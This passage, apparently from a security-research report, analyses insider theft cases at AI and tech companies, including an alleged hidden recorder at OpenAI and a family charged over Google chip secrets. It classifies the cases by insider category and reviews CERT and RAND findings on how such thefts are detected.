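| Who receives the safety concern | Does SB 53 protect the report? | Could the employee be a passive insider? |
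|---|---|---|
| State attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | No, because the law permits the report |
| A manager, or safety staff with authority to investigate | Yes | No, because the law permits the report |
| An outside safety group or a journalist | No | Only if the recipient has a malicious purpose and the employee knows it |
| A rival company | No | Yes, if the employee knows the rival wants the company's secrets |

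The insider categories concern unauthorised acts, so the law affects how a disclosure is classified. A company policy cannot make a legally protected report malicious. A disclosure without that protection may break a contract and justify a dismissal, but it is not necessarily malicious and may not involve any adversary.

SB 53 would probably not protect anything the researchers told METR or Greenblatt. It could still protect them if they had also reported dangers to their managers and OpenAI dismissed them for doing so. An employee who shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would presumably cite the mishandling of information as its reason.

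The act did not exist when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. California already protected employees who reported suspected violations of law to the government or to management, but weak security is not always illegal. A similar memo sent to board members in 2026 might be protected if the board counted as having authority over him and the security problem created a catastrophic risk. Sharing the brainstorming memo with outside researchers would still not be protected.

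The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, also allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither METR nor an independent researcher qualifies as a government official.

### Why conversations rarely reach court

An employer's systems often keep a record when an employee copies files, as Google's did with Ding and Levandowski, but not when someone explains a design from memory. In OpenAI's 2026 investigation, the phones reportedly showed that staff had been in contact with Greenblatt, but the disappearing messages may have left no record of what they discussed.

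A company that sues has to identify the secret and show that the defendant disclosed it. xAI had trouble doing this with Xuechen Li's interview presentation because it had no recording of what he told OpenAI. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove that an employee who gave information to a nonprofit for free intended to benefit someone else economically.

Even a company with good evidence may prefer not to sue. It would have to explain the secret to a court, hand over internal messages and possibly defend its own safety record, and it would probably recover little money from a researcher. Dismissal is much simpler, because a California employer can usually dismiss an employee without proving misconduct, as long as the reason is not an unlawful one such as retaliation.

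Some conversations leave evidence, such as the messages between Chang Liu and Yu-Ting Peng that Apple found on company laptops. A listener can also testify about what someone said. A news article can show that somebody talked, but it rarely identifies the person. After The Information reported on Astra, OpenAI searched for the source and dismissed three people, but it has not publicly said that any of them was the source.

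## A hidden recorder at OpenAI and a group of engineers charged over Google secrets

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in 2026 in a room where the company's executives met. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, eight days after OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers. No published evidence connects his case to the dismissals.

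In February of the same year, a federal grand jury in northern California had indicted three engineers from one family, who allegedly passed Google's secrets to one another while working for different companies. Neither case has reached trial, so almost all the details of both are allegations.

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder around September 30, 2026, concealed with toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around September 28 and encrypted its contents.

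The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

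The footage dates from October 5. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes it as showing Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found the device five days earlier, so he was more likely looking for it. The footage is still strong evidence against him, because he entered a room without permission and looked exactly where the device had been hidden.

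The complaint also alleges that he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Before his arrest, he allegedly left a bag unattended in another room containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators also accuse him of using his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder, including how to start recording when someone speaks, listen live through a web browser and encrypt the memory card.

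Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Because the charge covers attempts, they need not show that the recorder captured anything valuable or that anyone else heard the recordings. They also need not prove an intent to benefit a foreign government, the element that failed in Linwei Ding's case.

### From speech to files

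OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said in October that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating when OpenAI said this. The statement did not mention other material, such as research notes and product plans.

In November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of which captured people talking at OpenAI over the course of September. Many involved "discussions of what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. If OpenAI is right that the recorder behind the television was installed on about September 28, it cannot have made most of these recordings, and Alfozan must have used another device, such as the one in the bag,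 or hidden the same recorder somewhere earlier.

Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's October statement, because the files may have contained no weights, code or customer data. But the case may no longer be only about speech.

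### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors describe a close relationship between Alfozan and people in the Saudi government. They say he was in frequent WhatsApp contact during 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the royal family who wanted him to join a planned AI venture in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" this person allegedly wrote in May 2026. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. CNBC also reported that he was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that lists a prince as a fellow partner, but did not report any accusation against the prince.

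The day after the arrest, Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their one-way business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail bond.

Prosecutors have not publicly accused a Saudi official of directing the recording, or anyone in Saudi Arabia of asking for the recordings or receiving them. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) noted in October that prosecutors had not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. The reported messages concern a job. The tickets and the bail offer came after the arrest, so they are better evidence that the Saudi government wanted to help him than that it had known what he was doing.

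Alfozan's lawyers said he had bought his family one-way tickets for October 12, planning to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had an interview for citizenship in November. Prosecutors said he was "mere days" from fleeing to a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States.

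His lawyers stressed that he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the recorders were allegedly installed. That argument weakened when prosecutors said the recordings came from throughout September, since he may already have been recording when he bought the tickets. One of his messages supports his account better. He allegedly told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, which suggests that he expected to keep his job for some time, though he was also considering a later move.

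### Detention and release

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on October 19, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The consulate's offer to pay his bail counted against him. Tse asked whether the consulate would still pay if he set bail at $10 million, and compared the offer to a blank check. Bail gives a defendant a financial reason to return to court, but not if a government will pay any amount.

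In November the defence asked Tse to reconsider, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. On November 24, Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond.

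Alfozan has to pay $500,000 of the bond, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). This probably also resolved the judge's objection to the consulate's money, because Alfozan and his friends would lose a great deal if he fled. He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

Tse was deciding whether Alfozan would come back for trial, and his remark concerned the theory that a foreign government was behind the recording. He did not rule on whether Alfozan planted the device. The Jerusalem Post overstated the ruling by reporting it as a finding that prosecutors had not shown enough proof that Alfozan was spying on the company.

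The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to flee as before. The court scheduled a hearing for December 3, but no outcome appears to be public. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

### An insider in a room he could not enter

Ding and Levandowski copied files that their jobs allowed them to open. Alfozan was allowed into OpenAI's offices but not into the conference room, and had no right to hear the conversations there. He still counts as an insider because he had authorised access to the building and the company's systems, which he allegedly used to go further than he was permitted. An outsider would first have had to get into the building, and could not have used the internal tool to look up rooms and calendars.

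The recordings could have given him information that files often lack. According to the complaint, people in the room frequently discussed unpublished research, product plans, strategic decisions and dealings with governments. Executives may discuss a decision for weeks before anyone writes it down, so a recorder can capture their doubts and rejected options as well as the final plan. However, the listener may need to sort through many hours of talk to find anything useful.

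Covert recording also avoids the computer logs that helped identify people in other cases. A recorder that draws power from a television and stores sound on its own memory card need not connect to the company's network. Somebody found the device at OpenAI, and the company then identified a suspect partly from camera footage. To prevent such recording, a company would have to search and lock its meeting rooms and disable the spare ports. These measures are closer to the physical protection of a nuclear plant than to the monitoring of computer accounts.

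If the allegations are true, Alfozan was an active non-violent insider. The distinction between copying files and telling an adversary what one knows does not mention recordings, but a secret recording belongs with copying because it captures other people's words by stealth and requires access to the room rather than knowledge of the subject. If he had legitimately attended a meeting and later knowingly described it to an adversary from memory, he would have been a passive insider. Prosecutors also say he secretly photographed confidential files, which would make him active even without the recording.

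The recording was protracted if he made the September files, because he would have collected many conversations over several weeks. It would be closer to an abrupt act if prosecutors could prove only that he installed the one device on September 28.

Collusion is unproved. In the alleged messages, a royal tried to hire Alfozan, as Uber wanted to hire Google's engineers. On the public evidence, Alfozan acted alone. A message in which someone asked him about OpenAI's plans, or proof that he had sent anyone a recording, would change that conclusion.

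### One family and three employers

The family case has strong allegations of collusion, because prosecutors charged the defendants with conspiracy. The defendants are Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her younger sister Soroor Ghandali, who lived together in San Jose. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, dated February 18, 2026, names Google as one of three victim companies and calls the others Company 2 and Company 3.

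Samaneh Ghandali worked full-time at Google from 2019 and moved to a chip security team in April 2021. Her sister interned at Google from March to June 2022 and joined Company 3 that November. Khosravi applied to Google more than forty times, but Google never hired him. In April 2022 he joined Company 2, identifiable as Qualcomm by its Snapdragon phone chips.

The sisters allegedly uploaded Google's files to a messaging app based outside the United States, in channels with names such as "Samaneh's Project", "Soroor's Project" and "Mohammad's Project". Samaneh uploaded more than 300 files between August 2021 and July 2023, and Soroor uploaded more than 35 during her internship. Soroor uploaded some of Google's security documents on April 10, 2022, and one of them was opened the same day on a laptop that prosecutors associate with the couple.

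Files then allegedly turned up on other employers' computers. Prosecutors say Khosravi received Google material on his Company 2 work laptop on at least four dates in 2022 and 2023, as well as in the first two months of 2023. Soroor had Google documents on her Company 3 laptop in July 2023, more than a year after she left Google.

The evidence against Soroor on this point is stronger. The FBI found the documents themselves on her laptop, but on Khosravi's it found traces indicating that they had once been there. The indictment describes file names that match Google's documents. His lawyers could argue that a matching name does not prove what was in a file, but that would be harder to argue for a long list of distinctive names, especially as the family's other devices contained many of the same documents.

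### Affidavits and photographs

Google first caught Soroor in June 2022, when its security systems detected that she had downloaded internal files to a USB drive. She signed an affidavit saying that she had deleted everything and sent nothing outside the company. Google apparently did not discover the files she had already sent through the messaging app.

In July 2023 Google detected Samaneh's uploads to the same application, and an investigator interviewed her. In an affidavit to Google on August 18, she admitted uploading non-public information in breach of company policy but swore that she had not shared it with anyone. Google cut off her access and dismissed her in September. Prosecutors say both sisters' affidavits were false, but the sharing is still only alleged.

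On the day Samaneh signed, someone used the couple's laptop to search for ways to delete the messaging app and its history, and to look up how long a phone company kept "messages to print out for court". Five days later, according to the indictment, someone began using her iPhone to photograph Khosravi's work screens. Photographing a screen is slow, but it creates no record of a file leaving the company. On one of the family's laptops, the FBI later found more than 800 photographs of screens showing Google or Company 2 material.

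On the night of December 6, 2023, her phone was used to take about 24 photographs of Company 2's chip security specifications in 45 minutes. The couple flew to Iran the next day. While they were there, her laptop was used to open at least 19 of the photographs, and Khosravi opened or downloaded other Company 2 secrets.

### Phone chips and the Iran allegation

The case has little to do with AI. Most of the charged material concerns the security and cryptography of processors for phones and other mobile devices. The Google chip involved, Tensor, runs the company's Pixel phones and is different from the tensor processing units in Ding's case. The charged material included no model weights, and the only AI item described in the indictment is staff training material about the chip's components, including the machine learning accelerator that runs AI features on the phone.

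The documents included Google's threat models and attack plans, in which its engineers worked out how somebody might break into the chip. These could help a competitor improve its own security or a hacker attack phones.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says in its full title that the defendants transferred data to locations "including Iran". The specific acts in the indictment are more narrowly described. The indictment says the couple opened and downloaded Company 2's files while in Iran, but it does not identify anyone there who received them. It also says Khosravi was once a lieutenant in Iran's army, which is weak evidence of a government connection because Iran requires most men to serve. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, so they do not need to prove that the defendants meant to benefit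 Iran's government.

The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction for allegedly destroying evidence. The obstruction count carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each theft count.

Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*, which reports no plea from either sister. All three defendants were free on bond, and the judge agreed to end their house arrest and remove their ankle monitors once they had secured the bonds. No later ruling appears to be public, and the case still seems to be pending.

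### Insiders at different companies

In this case, the same person could be an insider at one company and an external adversary at another. At a nuclear plant, it is usually clear whether an insider's partner is another insider or an external adversary, because there is only one facility to protect.

| Defendant | In relation to Google | In relation to Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Samaneh Ghandali | Active non-violent insider until Google cut off her access in 2023 | External adversary who photographed her husband's screens |
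| Soroor Ghandali | Active non-violent insider during her internship, then external adversary | No theft charged |
| Khosravi | External adversary who received files | Active non-violent insider |

These categories depend on the allegations being true. No count charges anyone with stealing from Company 3, although the FBI recovered traces from Soroor's phone of at least one document marked as Company 3's confidential property.

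The sisters' internships and jobs at Google overlapped for about three months in 2022, when they would have been two colluding insiders at one company. For the rest of the period, the collusion was between people at different companies. Samaneh had access to Google's designs, while Khosravi and later Soroor worked for chip companies where those designs could be useful. After Samaneh lost her access, the family could still get Company 2's secrets through Khosravi. Each alleged theft continued over a long period.

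The indictment does not accuse Company 2 or Company 3 of requesting Google's files or knowing about them. An employee can bring a rival's documents to work without telling the employer, perhaps to do the job better. If that happened here, the family members colluded only with each other.

Careless storage could innocently explain some of the evidence, but not how Google's documents reached work laptops at two other companies, or why the couple photographed Khosravi's screens the night before they flew to Iran. People who live together share computers, and someone could keep their own files in a channel named after a relative. Samaneh's affidavit is consistent with that explanation.

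### What each company could see

Google told Fox Business that routine security monitoring had uncovered the alleged theft, according to KTVU's *Three engineers charged with allegedly stealing Google trade secrets* (2026). Google's systems logged transfers to the messaging application, but Samaneh's uploads continued for nearly two years before Google detected them in July 2023. Even a faster response would have shown Google only that its files had left, because it could not inspect Khosravi's laptop at Company 2, where some of them allegedly went.

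Company 2's monitoring was meant to stop its own secrets from leaving, but Google's documents were coming in. Software that looks for Company 2's project names or confidentiality labels would probably miss a Google file. Khosravi had signed an agreement not to bring in anyone else's confidential information, but Company 2 could not tell from the signed agreement what was on a laptop.

The photographs were hard for Company 2 to notice because Khosravi had permission to display the documents and his wife's phone was not on its network. Company 2 had a better chance of noticing the trip to Iran. It forbade staff to take its equipment to Iran or use its systems from there, and it tracked the internet addresses people logged in from. It might have seen an Iranian address if Khosravi connected directly, but not if he hid his location or opened files he had already saved.

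Company 3 hired Samaneh as a security researcher in May 2024, eight months after Google dismissed her and two months after the FBI searched the family's home. Company 3 may not have known why she had left Google, because former employers often confirm only a person's job title and dates of employment, partly to avoid being sued over an accusation.

Companies could share warnings about suspected thefts, but a mistaken warning might end an innocent engineer's career. Companies could also search new employees' laptops for rivals' documents. But a company that found some would know it had stolen material and could be liable if it did nothing. This gives companies a legal reason either to search carefully or to avoid searching.

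The FBI did not face these limits. On March 26, 2024, agents with a warrant seized the family's phones, personal computers and work laptops. They could then compare the date of an upload from Google with the date a file appeared at Company 2, and match the photographs on Samaneh's phone to the documents on her husband's screen. They also found that gaps in the three defendants' messages to one another between August and December 2023 partly matched, a pattern no single employer could have seen.

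## What the cases show about how insiders behave

If the accusations are true, most of the people in these cases secretly copied files their jobs allowed them to open. A court finding or guilty plea establishes this for only two of them. The table below assumes the accuser's account is correct or, where there is none, uses the most likely explanation. It leaves out people whom a company accused only of changing jobs, recruiting colleagues, or trying and failing to open a file.

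| Case | Category | Collusion | Abrupt or protracted | Material | Channel | Discovery | Standing of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Active non-violent | None shown | Protracted | AI supercomputer documents | Notes saved as PDFs, then personal cloud | Outsider's tip after he resigned | Found by a jury, upheld by the judge |
| Ding's intern, Google | Unwitting | None | Not applicable | Nothing; scanned his badge | Door reader | Camera footage | Her own testimony |
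| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Active non-violent | None shown | Mainly abrupt | Lidar designs, planning files | Work laptop to personal laptop | Inquiry after colleagues left | Copying admitted; guilty plea for one file |
| Two Google colleagues who joined Otto | Active non-violent | With Levandowski | Unclear | Eight documents | Google Drive exports | Unclear | Alleged |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Active non-violent | Claim against OpenAI dismissed | Abrupt | Source code | Personal cloud | Log review after he left | Alleged |
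| Jimmy Fraiture, xAI | Active non-violent | Claim against OpenAI dismissed | Unclear | Source code, meeting recording | AirDrop | Unclear | Alleged |
| Two xAI employees with work chats | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Work chats | Their own devices | Unclear | Keeping and sharing admitted |
| Eugene Ling, Scale AI | Active non-violent | Possible, with Mercor | Unclear | Over 100 customer documents | Personal Google Drive | Unclear | Alleged; bad intent denied |
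| Joanna Cohen, Palantir | Active non-violent | None shown | Closer to abrupt | Customer and sales documents | Slack, phone, photographs | Automatic alert | Copying admitted; purpose provisionally inferred |
| Chang Liu, after leaving Apple | External adversary | With Peng | Protracted | Dozens of hardware files | Login flaw | Unclear | Alleged |
| Yu-Ting Peng, Apple | Active non-violent, or passive if she only talked | With Liu | Unclear | Project and supplier details | Messages, work laptop | Unclear | Alleged |
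| Tang Tan, while at Apple | Active non-violent | None shown | Unclear | Supplier information | Email to himself | Unclear | Alleged |
| Apple job candidates | Active non-violent or passive | With OpenAI staff | Unclear | Parts, files, product plans | Job interviews | Unclear | Alleged |
| At least 11 other former Apple staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unspecified information | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged |
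| Apple's metal-finishing partner | Unwitting | None | Not applicable | Secret manufacturing process | Work for OpenAI | Unclear | Alleged |
| OpenAI employee who returned to Apple | Active non-violent | None shown | Unclear | Over 100 device files | Personal accounts | Forensic search during a lawsuit | Alleged |
| LLaMA leaker | Probably active non-violent | None shown | Abrupt | Model weights | Torrent | Public post | Inferred; no court case |
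| Mistral customer's employee | Probably active non-violent | None shown | Abrupt | Model weights | Hugging Face | Public post | Alleged by Mistral |
| Mythos contractor | Active non-violent or unwitting | Possible, with a forum group | Repeated use | Use of the model, not its weights | Vendor's system | Press report | Alleged |
| Claude Code release, Anthropic | None; an accident | None | Not applicable | Source code | Software update | Outsider noticed the file | Admitted by Anthropic |
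| Five researchers dismissed by OpenAI | None shown | None shown | Not applicable | A memo and disputed disclosures | Documents, conversations | Internal inquiry in 2026 | Alleged; one admitted sharing a memo |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Active non-violent | None shown | Protracted | Recordings, confidential files | Hidden recorder, Dropbox, photographs | Staff found the recorder | Alleged |
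| Samaneh Ghandali, Google | Active non-violent | With her family | Protracted | Chip security documents | Messaging app | Security monitoring | Alleged |
| Soroor Ghandali, Google | Active non-violent | With her family | Protracted | Chip security documents | Messaging app, USB drive | Monitoring caught the USB copying | Alleged |
| Mohammadjavad Khosravi, Company 2 | Active non-violent | With his family | Protracted | Phone chip specifications | Photographs of screens | FBI search | Alleged |

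### The count by category

The count includes each person once, regardless of the number of lawsuits or charges. It omits people whose number or category is too uncertain: the Apple job candidates, the 11 other former Apple staff, the two xAI employees with work chats and the Mythos contractor. Peng counts as active because Apple alleges that she helped Liu obtain information through her laptop.

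| Category | If the accounts are true | Admitted or found by a court |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting insider | 2 | 0 |
| Passive insider | 0 | 0 |
| Active non-violent insider | 17 | 2 |
| Active violent insider | 0 | 0 |

In the two established cases, a jury found intent on Ding's part, and Levandowski admitted taking one file to benefit himself and Uber. Cohen's would be a third if a final judgment confirmed what the judge has provisionally inferred about her purpose. The intern is not in the right-hand column because no court ruled on what she knew.

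Ding and Levandowski both worked for Google, each was starting a company, and federal prosecutors in northern California charged both. Two such similar cases are a poor basis for general claims about insiders at AI companies, so most of the patterns below depend on allegations.

No court has found collusion in any of these cases. The strongest allegation of it is the conspiracy charge against the Ghandali sisters and Khosravi. Among the 17 active insiders, five thefts look abrupt, five look protracted, and seven are unclear. Only the LLaMA and Mistral leaks involved model weights, and in both the likely leaker did not work for the developer.

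### Copying close to a resignation

Several people copied files shortly before they left. Levandowski made his large download 47 days before he resigned. xAI says Li made his upload three days before he resigned, and Cohen sent herself documents on the day she resigned. OpenAI says the employee who returned to Apple transferred some files on his last day.

CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, found the same pattern in a larger set of cases. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) used court records and news reports to study 48 thefts prosecuted in US courts. In 56 percent of them, the insider stole something within a month of resigning. The researchers cautioned that their percentages could not be confidently generalised to other cases.

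*Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013), a later CERT paper, examined the timing more closely. The researchers began with 93 thefts but could use only the 26 in which the insider stole before leaving, the employer found out afterwards, and the dates were accurate to within a day. They counted the days between each insider's last theft and departure, and fitted a geometric distribution to these counts. Under this model, each day, counting back from departure, has about a 2 percent chance of being the day of the last theft, provided no later day was. The share of last thefts within *d* days of departure is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.02049)^*d*. For 60 days this gives about 71 percent, close to the 70 percent the researchers obtained by simulation.

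The researchers concluded that a company could catch about 70 percent of thieves by reviewing their last two months of activity. That is too optimistic, because the reviewer would have to recognise every theft to catch that many. Their model also fitted the 26 cases poorly by their own statistical test. The figure covers only each thief's last theft, which may not be the important one. A review of Ding's last 60 days at Google would have shown the 66 files he uploaded in December 2023, but none of the charged uploads from 2022 and early 2023.

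Some insiders were not about to resign. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly uploaded files for almost two years until Google caught her, and Alfozan allegedly wrote that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. Extra checks on people who resign would do little to catch insiders like these.

### Ordinary access

Nearly all the active insiders used access they had for their work. The clearest exception is Alfozan, who was not allowed into the conference room. In the 2011 CERT study, 79 percent of insiders stole within their own area of responsibility.

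Insiders can depart from their usual work without breaking an access rule. Cohen had permission to open the sales documents she viewed, but some concerned industries she had never worked in. Levandowski was entitled to use the design server but had to look up how to log in. A company would therefore learn more by comparing each person's activity with their usual work than with their permissions.

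*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study by the American research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion about very different crimes. RAND was studying how insiders might threaten US nuclear weapons programmes. Few crimes had occurred at nuclear sites, so it used published reports and interviews with police and company security staff to study 62 crimes elsewhere, including thefts from banks, museums and armoured-car companies. Most of the insiders relied on existing security flaws, and only 29 percent of the crimes were well planned. Even heavily secured companies lost property to employees who used their routine access when security was lax.

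### A new job, a start-up, money or ideology

The most common apparent motive is a new job. Li, Fraiture, Ling, Cohen, Peng and the employee who returned to Apple all had another employer or were about to have one. Ding and Levandowski were building their own companies. Both motives involve money, but no one in the table is accused of simply selling files for cash.

Ideology might explain the LLaMA leak, because the leaker did not obviously profit, but nobody has publicly identified the person or their reasons. The motives of Alfozan and the Ghandali family are also uncertain. Prosecutors have described foreign contacts and travel in both cases but have not shown whom the defendants meant to help.

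The 1990 RAND study found that money was the main motive in all its groups of insiders, though a third of the 18 who acted alone had other reasons, such as anger at an employer or emotional disturbance. In the 2011 CERT study, 23 percent of insiders showed signs of job dissatisfaction. Such grievances are almost absent from the AI cases, but this may be because of who wrote the accounts. A company suing a former engineer has more reason to describe the rival's offer than to mention that it refused the engineer a promotion.

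CERT divided its 48 cases into two types. In 27, an "entitled independent" acted mostly alone and took work to a new job or side business. In the other 21, an "ambitious leader" recruited others or guided an insider as part of a larger plan. Levandowski resembles the leader, if his former colleagues did take documents for Otto. Cohen and Ling are closer to the independents, 37 percent of whom took information only in case they ever needed it. So when a company finds copied files but no sign that anyone used them, the insider may have had no specific plan for them.

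### How long discovery took

Seven cases have dates that allow at least a rough calculation of the delay between copying and discovery.

| Person | Copying | Discovery | Delay | Still employed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaneh Ghandali | From August 2021 | July 2023 | About 23 months | Yes |
| Linwei Ding | From May 21, 2022 | Late December 2023 | About 19 months | No, had just resigned |
| Anthony Levandowski | December 11, 2015 (main download) | Around October 2016 | About 10 months | No |
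| OpenAI employee who returned to Apple | Partly on June 2, 2026 | By October 9, 2026 | Up to 4 months from his last day | No |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | During September 2026 | Around September 30, 2026 | Up to a month | Yes |
| Xuechen Li | July 25, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | 17 days | No |
| Joanna Cohen | February 24, 2025 | Same day | None | Yes |

In four of the seven cases, the person had already resigned. Monitoring exposed Samaneh Ghandali, Li and Cohen. The other discoveries were prompted by an outsider's tip about Ding, a series of departures to join Levandowski, Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the recorder behind the television. The common claim that companies find such thefts only by chance is therefore too strong, though luck played a part.

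The two longest delays were in protracted thefts. The IAEA advises nuclear planners to consider that repeating an action makes detection more likely, and repetition may have eventually exposed Samaneh Ghandali. But small removals can go unnoticed, and the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* describes this as a particular problem at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powders or liquids. Nearly all the stolen weapons-usable material that authorities have seized appears to have come from such plants.

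The table exaggerates the difference because it counts the delay from the first act, which usually makes the delay longer when the theft lasts for months. Ding made the last upload of the 2022–2023 series in May 2023, and Google discovered it about eight months later, slightly less time than it took to discover Levandowski's download.

### Testing the prediction that insiders stop

Many of the people in these cases used accounts in their own names on systems that kept logs, but logs can only be used to identify someone if somebody reads them. Nobody at Google noticed Ding's uploads for 19 months, so the chance that someone would identify him in any given week was probably low. His case therefore probably doesn't contradict the IAEA's prediction, which is only that passive and active non-violent insiders will probably stop when identification is likely.

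People's behavior after an employer confronted them is a better test. A Google investigator questioned Ding on December 8, 2023, so Ding knew the company could trace an upload to him. He still copied the stolen documents to his own computer later that month. This is the best evidence against the IAEA's prediction, but it is not conclusive. The investigator had closed the case, and Ding was moving files he already held outside Google's systems, so he may have thought the danger had passed.

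The Ghandali case, if the indictment is accurate, suggests that confronting an insider can change their method. Five days after Samaneh Ghandali signed an affidavit for Google, someone began photographing her husband's work screens at another company with her phone. The confrontation seems to have ended the uploads from Google's systems but not the family's alleged thefts.

Attempts at concealment support the IAEA's view that non-violent insiders fear identification. Levandowski wiped his laptop, Ding had a colleague scan his badge, and Li allegedly deleted his logs. They seem to have cared about the risk of being identified, but they tried to reduce it and went ahead anyway.

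These cases don't show how many people were deterred by the risk of being identified, because an engineer who decides not to copy a file gives the company nothing to investigate. Moore and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in 2011, since their sample contained only insiders whom prosecutors had charged. A company could test whether the risk deters copying by warning some teams that a named reviewer will check every large transfer, leaving other teams under the usual rules, and comparing how often people in each group copy files. Until a company does this, the evidence that fear of identification affects how insiders copy files will be stronger than the evidence that it stops them.

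### Why people copied files under their own names

The insiders may have misjudged their chances of being caught, thought they were allowed to keep the files, or expected only a light penalty. These explanations can overlap, and each fits some people better than others.

The best-supported explanation is that insiders misjudge their chance of being caught. Levandowski, for example, may have considered only the evidence on his laptop and forgotten the server's records. Robert Hanssen, the FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, is an extreme example from outside AI. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites an official review that listed his confidence that he could "get away with it" among the reasons he began. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

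Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for nuclear security managers and chose cases to illustrate ten common mistakes, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Hanssen escaped detection for years and Ding for 19 months, so both had some reason to believe they wouldn't be caught, although they eventually were.

Some insiders, such as Ling, may have believed the copying was allowed. Ling apologised for having Scale's documents but denied any bad intent. The 2011 CERT study gives this explanation some support. Of its 48 insiders, 44 percent disregarded an intellectual property agreement, but only 31 percent used explicit deception. Almost half had helped develop what they took. The researchers thought many felt entitled to their own work, although they inferred this mostly from the circumstances and had interviews in only some cases. Entitlement is a weak explanation for Ding's copying, because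 he lied in an affidavit, and a person who thinks the copying is allowed has little reason to hide it.

There is less evidence that insiders expected weak penalties. Levandowski's pardon came 16 months before Ding's first upload, but nothing in the published evidence suggests Ding considered it. Judge William Alsup thought a sentence without prison would encourage others. But the severity of a sentence matters only to someone who thinks they could be caught, and people who hide their tracks seem to be relying mainly on not getting caught.

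### Cases that never become public

The table includes only thefts that somebody discovered and made public. Thefts of files are more likely to meet both conditions than secrets passed on in conversation, which seldom leaves a record. A company is also more likely to sue when the defendant can pay or a court can order it to stop using the material, as with OpenAI or Uber. Almost all the cases come from the United States, where civil complaints and indictments are usually public.

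Suppose 100 people secretly copy files and another 100 tell a rival what they know. If half of the copying but only one conversation in 50 becomes public, the record will contain 50 active insiders and two passive ones, even though the two groups were the same size. The count above may therefore include no passive insiders because they are rare, or because companies seldom catch them.

Older studies had similar problems. The 1990 RAND researchers began with 97 incidents and dropped 22, mainly because too little information was public or the crime was unsolved. They lost another 13 because the organisations, many of which had already received bad press and did not want more, would not cooperate. An AI company that is raising money or selling to governments has the same reason to deal with a theft quietly.

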